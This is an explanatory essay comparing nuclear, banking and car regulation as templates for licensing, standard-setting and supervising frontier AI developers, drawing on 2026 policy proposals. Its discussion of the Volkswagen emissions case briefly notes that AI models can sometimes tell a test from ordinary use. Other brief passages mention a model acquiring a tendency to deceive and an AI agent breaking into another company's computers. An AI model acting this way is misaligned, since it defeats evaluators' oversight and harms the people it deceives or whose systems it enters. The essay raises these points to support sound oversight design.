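# Nuclear power, banking and car regulation as models for governing frontier AI companies

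## The three industries and what they have in common

Private companies own most nuclear power plants, banks and car factories in the United States. Public officials decide whether a reactor may start up and whether a bank may open. They also write standards, send inspectors, and can fine a company, order it to repair products it has already sold, or take over a failing bank. Such companies are regulated private firms, meaning that they are privately owned but may operate only under continuing public permission and oversight. In 2026 many people, including the heads of three leading AI companies, proposed something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Their proposals borrow from all three industries, which work quite differently from one another.

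### The bargain

The arrangement is an implicit bargain. Private owners keep the profits and daily control, including hiring managers, choosing products and deciding where to invest. In return, they accept the need for public permission, along with public standards, inspection and sanctions. Permission usually takes the form of a licence that an authority grants before the activity begins. A bank's licence is called its charter. Government often adds a backstop by promising to bear some of the loss if things go badly enough. It insures bank deposits, and by statute it limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. Carmakers have no standing promise of this kind, but the Treasury rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2008 and 2009, so a backstop can exist without a prior commitment.

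This kind of regulation gives the public more than safety. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) lists what American policymakers historically wanted from utility companies: reliable service, no favouritism between similar customers, access for everyone, and rapid growth of the industry. Law that both restrains businesses and helps them grow is easy to misread. He notes that some people call it antimonopoly law, while others see only businesses that have got the government to work for them.

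Electricity and banking both belong to the tradition of utility regulation. Sitaraman does not name carmaking among the sectors in that tradition, and his criteria explain why. Utilities tend to sell services rather than goods, nearly everything else uses their output, and competition among them works badly, for instance because one network can serve a whole town more cheaply than two. Car buyers, by contrast, can go to another dealer. Governments regulate carmakers because cars kill people. So someone who wants AI regulated "like cars" is asking for safety rules, while someone who wants it regulated "like electricity" may also be asking for control over prices and access.

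### What can go wrong, and who watches

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material over an area far larger than the plant. The federal government held a monopoly on reactors and their fuel until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues those licences. Congress split it off in 1974 from an older agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC regulates safety, while in many states a utility commission decides what the owner may charge for electricity and whether the cost of a new plant may go into customers' bills.

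The accident that shaped the present regime came on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the public took fright all the same. David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor meltdown, had opened only 12 days earlier. The companies concluded that bad performance by any one of them would destroy confidence in all, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others. (Victor sits on its advisory board.)

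Banks are fragile for a different reason. They take deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and lend the money out for years, so even a sound bank cannot pay everyone at once. Once depositors suspect that others are about to withdraw, each has reason to withdraw first, and the fear can spread from a weak bank to healthy ones. Some 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Congress responded with the Banking Act of 1933, which created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Banking Act of 1935. The Federal Reserve had existed since 1913, but *Of course the government should regulate AI*, a column in the Los Angeles Times, points out that the Fed had no effective oversight of the industry until the 1935 Act.

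Three federal agencies now divide the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charters and examines national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The FDIC insures deposits, examines most of the remaining state banks, and winds up banks that fail. A bank has some choice of regulator because it can apply for either a state or a national charter.

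No meltdown or bank run lay behind the law on car safety. By the mid-1960s crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year, one or a few at a time, and the industry mostly blamed drivers. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the design of the cars, and the news that General Motors had hired detectives to look into Nader's private life did the company no good in Congress. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles and to make companies tell owners about defects. The agency in charge is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Of the three regimes this is the lightest at the entrance. A carmaker needs no federal licence, and no federal official approves the safety of a model before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that the car meets the safety standards, and the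 agency checks afterwards. (Exhaust emissions are different: under the Clean Air Act a new model needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it may be sold.)

The Los Angeles Times column concludes from cases like these, and from hydraulic mining, asbestos and coal dust, that regulation almost always arrives well after the damage. Banks and cars fit that rule. Nuclear power fits it only partly, because Congress required licences three years before the country's first commercial-scale power reactor, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started operating, and Three Mile Island led to a tightening of rules that already existed. That is a useful precedent for people who want AI rules before a disaster, but Congress could set the terms of entry in 1954 because the government still held the technology, whereas private companies developed frontier AI.

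### Harm to outsiders, moral hazard and capture

A company that owns a reactor already has good reason to prevent a meltdown. But there is a limit to how much its owners can lose, and other people's losses can go beyond it.

Third-party harm is damage to people who neither own the firm nor do business with it. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, gives the example of a chemical plant that explodes. The neighbours suffer, while the shareholders lose at most what they invested, because the law limits their liability. The article considers this tolerable as long as insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds can cover the damage. It argues that these tools fail when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for, so frontier AI needs rules that apply before harm occurs, such as licensing and independent testing. The argument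 seems sound for catastrophes, but compensation can still help a good deal after smaller accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, so regulators may well want both.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a bank has $100 in loans, funded by $95 from insured depositors and $5 from its owners. The owners' $5 is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first. The managers can switch to a gamble that gains $10 or loses $20 with equal probability, for an average loss of $5. If the gamble fails, the owners lose only their $5 and the deposit insurer pays the other $15. On average, the owners gain $2.50 and the insurer loses $7.50. The depositors have no reason to object, since their money is safe either way. Deposit insurance stops bank runs, but it therefore creates a need for supervision, which is continuing,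 discretionary oversight of one firm by officials with access to its internal information.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Companies can encourage this by choosing their regulator. In 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times column, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried urged Congress to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an underfunded agency with more duties than it could handle. The alternative was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had money, an aggressive record and a low opinion of crypto.

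Strict rules can also serve incumbents if only the biggest firms can afford to comply, which is what critics of the AI companies tend to have in mind. The Times Leader editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* predicts that industry-approved controls would give today's leaders "quasi-permanent status atop the AI industry", and compares them to NV Energy, a Nevada electric utility that fought hard to keep its monopoly. The editorial gives no evidence about motives, and a company can want rules both because they are necessary and because they would hurt its rivals. Whatever the companies' motives, someone designing the rules only needs to ask whether a capable newcomer could still enter the market.

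### From self-regulation to public ownership

The regulated private firm is near the middle of a range of regulatory arrangements. At one end, companies write their own rules and check themselves. The accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is at or near that end. They voluntarily pledged to monitor their systems and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and the document signalled no government regulation for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

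The next step towards state control is the self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds and that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency. American stockbrokers have the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the SEC oversees. Banks, nuclear operators and carmakers are under greater state control because they answer directly to public regulators. Partial state ownership goes further. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the public should own a half share in each of the largest AI companies. Ackerman (2026) demands full state ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Adam Thierer opposes any such move in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and observes that calls for central management or ownership accompany every major technological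 revolution.

Even supporters of self-regulation suggest that it depends on the threat of government intervention. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government can or should work out the rules for AI, yet it quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who holds that companies govern themselves partly to keep the state out. Victor sees the same motive in finance, biotechnology and aviation, and suspects that AI's biggest problem is that the government can no longer credibly threaten to step in. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, cites Meta as a warning. The company began a series of self-governance initiatives around 2018, and jury trials almost a decade later revealed that it had been concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

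In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026) recounts that two senators urged President Roosevelt to nationalise the banking system in 1933, and that he refused and turned to self-regulatory organisations in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Gruver wants self-regulatory organisations for AI too. But the 1934 Act dealt with the securities markets. Banks got deposit insurance and stronger federal oversight in 1933 and 1935, so the episode supports government regulation of private firms at least as well as it supports self-regulation.

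Regulators oversee publicly owned operators too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, owns several nuclear reactors and needs licences from the NRC just as a private operator does.

### Frontier AI developers and the debate of 2026

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Lawmakers partly decide where the frontier begins. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have provisions that apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead proposes requiring tests for models above a threshold of compute, the amount of calculation used in training.

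In May 2023, before the present debate, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for large AI efforts. Nine days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), he warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law.

In 2026 the government began to act on the risks of frontier AI without established rules. Many officials concluded from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that frontier models endanger computer security. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to freeze access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the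 crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

By the middle of July all three chief executives had published plans, and other writers soon added theirs. Amodei points to cars, aeroplanes and drugs as models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) summarises Hassabis's model as FINRA and Altman's as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman has also compared intelligence to a utility like electricity or water. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic likens the outside evaluators now working in its offices to bank examiners. Victor points to the nuclear industry's institute, and Khan to chartered banks, pharmaceuticals and nuclear materials.

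These models are not interchangeable, even within Amodei's list. American carmakers certify the safety of their own products, while aircraft designs and new drugs need official approval before sale. Amodei uses the aviation regulator as his template. He expects the comparison to go out of date, because the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear materials, and he would then consider harsher measures.

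Agreement among the three chief executives has not produced a federal regime. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in December 2026, California and New York required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois would soon make frontier developers hire independent auditors. The federal government had only improvised measures, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare this to software that programmers keep patching because they never find time to rebuild it, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency.

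Such an agency, or whatever body did the work in its place, would have seven tasks:

1. Admitting firms, which includes deciding whether each new product needs permission of its own.
2. Setting the standard that a firm must meet.
3. Supervising firms from the inside, as bank examiners do, and as the NRC's resident inspectors do at power stations.
4. Sharing the work with the industry without handing it over.
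5. Assigning the cost of a disaster among the firm, its insurers and the public.
6. Ordering corrections, from the recall of a product to the takeover of a company.
7. Regulating prices, profits and access, if AI turns out to have the economics of a utility.

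## Deciding who may operate and what may be released

A company may not load fuel into a reactor until it has convinced the NRC that the plant is safe. A carmaker may certify a new model itself and put it on sale. Bank regulators closely examine the people and money behind a new bank, then leave most product decisions to its managers. People have proposed versions of all three approaches for AI. The approaches differ greatly in how long a company must wait to release a new product and in who has to prove what.

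### Reactors

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains that every American nuclear plant now running, except the two newest units at Vogtle in Georgia, got its permission in two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a safety analysis report that describes the design and the site and analyses hypothetical accidents. NRC staff check the report against the regulations and assess the environmental impact, an independent committee of experts does its own review, and a public hearing follows. Once the design is final, the company applies for an operating licence and adds its operating and emergency procedures. The second application leads to a hearing only if someone affected asks for one.

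Under this system a company can spend billions on a plant before learning whether it may run it. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply instead for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the owner may load fuel only after the NRC has verified the results. The NRC cleared Vogtle Unit 3 to load fuel on 3 August 2022, according to its *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*. A company can also settle some questions early. An early site permit approves a location, and a design certification approves a standard design for use at any suitable site. Later applicants can rely on both without arguing the same points again.

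Under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, the applicant normally has to prove its case. The NRC also bills the applicant for staff time, at $317 an hour in fiscal year 2024. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) puts six past design certifications at between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours each, which would cost between $34 million and $82 million at the 2024 rate.

NuScale Power filed its 12,000-page application for a small reactor design at the end of December 2016. The NRC accepted it in March 2017, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* records, and finished its safety review in August 2020, within the planned 42 months. Fortune (2023) reported that the rule certifying the design took effect only in late February 2023, more than six years after the application. Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators,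 analysts* puts the review at over a quarter of a million staff hours and about $70 million in fees, which fits the NRC's hourly rates. In World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, the company claims to have spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the information behind the application. A careful designer would have had to do much of that engineering and testing anyway, so regulation accounts for only part of that sum.

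The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) blames both sides for the difficulties in reviewing NuScale's design. NuScale applied before it had finished the design. Its tests of a new emergency cooling valve during the review led to design changes and new analysis, so the staff had to revisit work they had already done. But the NRC had split the review among specialists who did not always know how much their part mattered to the plant's overall safety, and it never gave NuScale an estimate of the hours it would bill.

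A regulator of frontier AI would have the same problem, but worse, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, and often afterwards. The regulator could start early and review a model that will change, or wait for the finished model and delay its release by the full length of the review.

Nuclear reviews can go faster than NuScale's. In March 2026, the NRC approved construction of TerraPower's plant in Wyoming after a technical review of less than 18 months, although the design was new. The approval came during a wider reform of nuclear licensing. TerraPower still needs an operating licence.

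### Banks and cars

The founders of a national bank apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Under its chartering regulation, the OCC considers whether the founders know banking law, whether the managers and directors are competent, and whether the bank has enough capital for its plans, can reasonably expect to make a profit, and will operate safely. Profitability matters because continued losses use up the capital that protects the deposit insurer. A profitability test would be awkward for an AI developer that expects to spend investors' money for years.

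The founders have to show that their bank should be approved. According to PYMNTS, the OCC asks them in guidance issued in 2026 to have governance, risk management and compliance systems already in place, and warns that discussions with its staff may not make up for a weak application. They can expect to wait six to eight months for conditional approval and about another year for final approval, Bank Director reports. They also need deposit insurance from the FDIC.

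Filing fees are trivial compared with the capital. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) gives state medians of $3,000 for the fees and $1.5 million for the capital, though New York indicated that a bank in New York City might need over $30 million. Unlike NuScale's fees, this capital stays in the bank and still belongs to the owners. Once chartered, the bank can usually introduce a new kind of loan or account without asking permission again.

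An American carmaker certifies its own vehicles by attaching a label to each one. It must take reasonable care that the certification is true, which in practice means testing, but it does not pay or wait for approval. It only has to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration its name, address and a description of its products within 30 days of starting production. The agency later buys and tests some cars. To force a correction, it must show that a car breaks a standard or has a safety defect.

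In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval from a member state's authority before it can sell a new car model. A technical service tests sample vehicles or watches the maker test them, and the authority checks that the factory can keep producing cars that match the sample. One country's approval is valid throughout the Union. The maker pays for the tests but can run them while it develops the car, so the delay is modest for a product that takes years to design.

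Advance approval can also miss deliberate cheating. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved Volkswagen's diesel cars because their software detected the laboratory emissions test and switched on the full exhaust controls only during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. AI models can also sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, so a regulator that tests them before release still needs evidence of how they behave afterwards.

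### The firm, the model or the use

A charter gives permission to a firm, while type approval gives it to a product. Lawmakers can also regulate uses, which puts the duties on the employer or hospital that relies on an AI system. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), argues that the law on frontier AI should start with the firm.

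Their example of the trouble with regulating uses is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. Read literally, it could have required an employer to write an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. Rules for users also do little about dangers that arise in training. An employer cannot tell whether the model it uses has acquired a tendency to deceive people, and could not remove that tendency.

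Rules for AI models usually use training compute to decide which models they cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million). In the same month OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, whose ability came largely from new training methods and extra computation for each answer. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at programming. Compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data. They could base the rules on dangerous abilities instead, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

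Ball and Ramakrishnan defend regulating the firm by comparing banks with drug companies. A pill does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They consider AI closer to banking because the safety of a widely used model depends on the developer continuing to monitor and protect it. Rules for the firm can also cover problems that no test of a released model would reveal, such as careless protection of a valuable algorithm, or a powerful model that the developer uses only internally, perhaps to trade on financial markets. Their sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one.

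It is a fairly weak objection that a developer might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among several companies. Banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that a regulator would probably notice the split.

The objection that dangerous abilities spread is harder to answer. If a cheap model from a small or foreign developer could help someone make a biological weapon, a threshold of $1 billion would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. They maintain that the leading firms would still pose special risks and need their own rules, and that society would have to invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure. That seems right, but it means that regulating the leading firms mainly gains time and information.

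The choice of target also leaves open what should happen when a covered firm wants to release a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports, plus an extra disclosure before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. A legislature could add a test or a veto at the same point. It can therefore combine the two approaches, using the size of the firm to decide who is covered and important releases to decide when officials take a closer look.

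### AI rules and proposals so far

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can seek an exception but must persuade the Commission. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

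These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release. In that respect, Europe's rules for AI models resemble American car regulation more than Europe's type approval for cars.

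New York's RAISE Act combines the two targets. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts its main duties on companies that both train frontier models and exceed the $500 million revenue threshold. These companies must also register with the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also charters the state's banks, oversees them. Unlike a bank charter, registration involves no review of managers, capital or business plan before the company may operate, so the closest parallel is the notice that a carmaker sends to the federal agency.

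OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes a mandatory federal evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, would conduct the evaluation. The center could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the center missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

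That last provision reverses the nuclear rule. A reactor stays shut while the NRC deliberates, so delay hurts the applicant. Under OpenAI's plan, delay would benefit any developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny, and Congress could turn the evaluation into a formality by underfunding the center. OpenAI does ask for proper funding, and for the requirement to begin only once the center has enough expertise. A law could also address this problem by letting the center extend the deadline when it finds a specific danger.

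The nuclear model is more visible in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which describes a gradual path to licensing. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a "safety case", a structured argument of the kind that nuclear operators make, and regulators might eventually have to approve each run before it starts. Regulators could also use independent tests to decide whether a model may be released. Governments could enforce these rules by denying large stocks of advanced chips to companies that refused oversight. The scheme depends on frontier training continuing to need huge amounts of compute, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it.

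### How long a review can take

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one Capabilities Index. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median model at the top of that index stayed there for about seven weeks.

Suppose a finished model must wait 30 days for review, the period suggested for one proposed industry body. If only one developer has to wait, it loses 61% of a typical seven-week lead and has 19 days left. If every developer has to wait, each model keeps its full lead because its successor also arrives 30 days later. The public then receives every improvement a month late, which is a real but moderate drawback. Equal treatment therefore matters almost as much as speed, and a national regulator cannot guarantee it for foreign competitors.

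Now suppose the review takes 18 months, roughly the upper limit for TerraPower's technical review. That is 78 weeks, enough time for 11 successive leaders at the median pace. By the time a developer received approval to release a model, it would probably have stopped using that model internally. Equal treatment would not help much, because developers could keep using newer models themselves while their customers stayed 18 months behind. The regulator would also struggle, because if five companies each submitted two models a year, it would have 15 reviews in progress at any time, compared with about one under the 30-day rule.

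The comparison makes delay look somewhat worse than it is, since a model can still earn money after it loses first place. But long reviews are more practical for reactors than for AI models, because a reactor's initial operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and NuScale's 42-month review would be less than a tenth of that. A slow, thorough examination makes more sense for an AI developer's management, security and testing procedures, which change more slowly than its models. The check on each release then has to be short, unless it reveals a danger serious enough to justify a long delay.

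### Who gets shut out

The classic account of why incumbents welcome strict rules is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry with enough political power will use it to control entry. A subsidy would attract new firms to share the money, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains for existing firms. Those few firms have a strong reason to lobby, while each customer loses too little to resist much. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also wrote that the FDIC had used its power over deposit insurance to reduce the entry of new banks by 60%.

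The number of new banks receiving charters fell from an average of 185 a year from 1960 to 2006 to fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024, according to *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026). Regulators had tightened the rules after the financial crisis. In 2009, for example, the FDIC began holding new banks to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three.

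But interest rates had also fallen close to zero, which hurts new banks most because they have no older loans at higher rates and keep much of their money in short-term assets. Adams and Gramlich modelled new bank openings by county from 1976 to 2013 and concluded that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation. They also noticed that established banks had cut back on expanding into new areas, which rules aimed only at new banks cannot explain.

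Few new banks appeared even after the Federal Reserve's main rate passed 5% in 2023 and community banks earned more, so low rates can hardly be the whole explanation for the decline. New banks also had not returned after the FDIC cut its period of closer supervision for them back to three years in 2016. Jones and colleagues attribute most of the decline to technology, because online banking lets a large bank serve distant customers without a local branch. They find that regulation reduces entry too, but they measure it partly by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers the whole economy. Technology spending has also risen along with much else, so a national model cannot easily isolate its effect. Regulation probably contributed to the decline, but nobody seems to have measured its share well.

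Defenders of AI rules can reply that size thresholds spare small firms. Even the smallest bank needs a charter, while a start-up that spends $50 million a year on research would fall far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. A company at that threshold could afford a good deal of regulation. Fees as high as NuScale's, paid in a single year, would take 7% of a $1 billion research budget. The EU's compute threshold protects small firms less, because it ignores the size of the developer and will reach smaller companies as computation gets cheaper.

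Delays would probably harm a serious newcomer more than fees would. An established developer can earn money from its existing models during a review, but a company with a single unreleased model must rely on its investors' money. A regulator that wants to keep the market open should therefore commit to a deadline for each review and review a newcomer's model as promptly as an established developer's.

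## Setting the standard a firm must meet

A regulator that wants fewer drivers to lose control of their cars could set four kinds of standard. A prescribed design would require a particular device in every car. A performance test would require every model to complete a difficult manoeuvre without spinning. A numerical risk target would cap the expected rate of loss-of-control crashes. A duty to manage risk would require each carmaker to run a competent programme for finding and reducing the danger.

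The choice of standard depends largely on what the regulator knows. A regulator cannot sensibly prescribe a design until somebody has found one that works. A performance test has to imitate the danger well, and a risk target needs a credible way to calculate the odds of rare events. A duty to manage risk requires the least from the regulator at the outset, because the firm works out the details, but officials then have to judge how well the firm has done this.

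### A driving test for cars

American law pushes car regulators towards performance tests. Under the 1966 Act, a safety standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because the rule did not specify the crash-test dummy precisely enough for repeated tests to give the same result.

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) phased in a requirement for it between 2008 and 2011, and NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) sets out the test. A machine turns the steering wheel, so the driver's skill does not affect the result. The test first finds the steering angle that produces a fixed, moderate sideways force at 80 km/h, which adjusts the test to each car's steering.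 Then, as the car coasts at 80 km/h, the machine swings the wheel one way and then the other, holds it there for half a second and returns it to the centre. It repeats this with larger and larger swings, starting to the left in some runs and to the right in others.

One second after the steering wheel returns to the centre, the car must be rotating at no more than 35% of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20%. A maker could meet both limits with a car that hardly responds to steering, so in the larger swings of the wheel an ordinary car must also move at least 1.83 metres sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start. The standard also fixes the grip of the road surface and the maximum wind speed, so anyone with the equipment can repeat the test and should get the same result.

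But the standard also prescribes equipment. The system must be able to brake each of the four wheels separately, and it must limit understeer, in which a car keeps going straight when the driver turns. The standard has no driving test for understeer, but the maker must explain on request how its system deals with it. Regulators often have to combine kinds of standard in this way when they can test only part of what they care about.

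### The odds of a meltdown

Regulators can't test a reactor by letting it melt down, so they have to judge its safety by analysis. Early nuclear regulation was mostly deterministic, which Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines as assessing safety without considering how probable an accident is. A designer had to show, for example, that the plant could survive a break in its largest cooling pipe. Probabilistic risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely each sequence of failures is and what the consequences would be. The NRC published the first comprehensive study of this kind in 1975.

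Engineers often use a fault tree, which starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Take a plant that needs electricity to cool its core. Suppose it loses power from the grid once in 20 years on average, and each of its two backup diesel generators fails to start one time in 20. If both fail, the staff have a one in ten chance of not restoring power before the core is damaged. All these things must happen together, so the analyst multiplies:

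1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/80,000 per year

This assumes that the two generators fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance that something disables both at once, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both rises from 0.25% to about 1.25%, and core damage becomes five times as likely, at one in 16,000 per year. At Fukushima in 2011, for example, an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami then disabled nearly all the diesel generators. A full study analyses thousands of sequences and adds up their frequencies. The total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that would seriously damage the fuel.

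Under the NRC's safety goals, adopted in 1986, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of sudden death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to cancer deaths in the area. Deaths are harder to calculate than damage to the core, so the agency also uses simpler targets. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives these as core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000.

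A one-in-10,000 annual risk of core damage at each reactor adds up across the 94 reactors in the United States. Over 40 years they would run for 3,760 reactor-years. If each reactor only just met the target, the expected number of core damage accidents would be 3,760 ÷ 10,000, or 0.376. The chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.376), or about 31%.

The plants' own studies give a lower figure. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) found that estimates for 61 reactors averaged about one in 20,000 per year, which makes the 40-year chance 17%. The accident record suggests a higher rate. American reactors of the usual type had suffered one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, Siu and colleagues derive a statistical estimate of three in 10,000 per year, which would make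 the 40-year chance 68%. They object that such estimates treat all plants as identical and ignore decades of improvements. That is a good objection, but a single accident is also too little evidence to confirm the lower estimates.

Even these estimates are incomplete. Siu and colleagues note that published ranges usually omit sabotage, ageing equipment and errors in the model itself, and no list of accident sequences can include one that nobody has thought of. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the studies ignored used fuel in storage pools. However, core damage does not always lead to a large release, as Three Mile Island showed.

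The NRC therefore does not rely on the total alone. Risk assessment works better for comparing a plant before and after a change, because many of the errors affect both results equally. It has also revealed neglected dangers. The 1975 study found that a small pipe break could matter more than the large break designers had concentrated on. Later studies of complete power failure led to a new rule in 1988, more than two decades before the Fukushima accident.

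### Invented recessions and the duty to check a model

Every year the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and calculates what it would do to the largest American banks. In this stress test, the Fed does not say how likely the recession is. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed estimated that the 22 banks it tested would together lose about $550 billion and still stay above their minimum capital requirements. The results help set how much capital each bank must have.

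A stress test covers only the scenarios its designers choose. In the main scenario of February 2023, interest rates fell. Silicon Valley Bank failed the next month, after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds and depositors had withdrawn their money. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but passing it would have shown little about whether the bank could survive rising rates.

Banks could also arrange their business to suit the test, which is partly why the Fed long kept the details of its models confidential. Banks complained that they could not plan for requirements they could not predict, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models. AI regulators would face the same trade-off, since a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model on them.

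Bank regulators also expect banks to check the statistical models that help them decide whom to lend to and which payments look fraudulent. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts who understand the model and have enough independence and standing in the bank to get it changed. These experts should examine the model's assumptions and data, compare its results with what happens, and keep monitoring it, because a model can become less accurate as customers or markets change. Banks should usually validate a model before first using it. If a bank cannot wait, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

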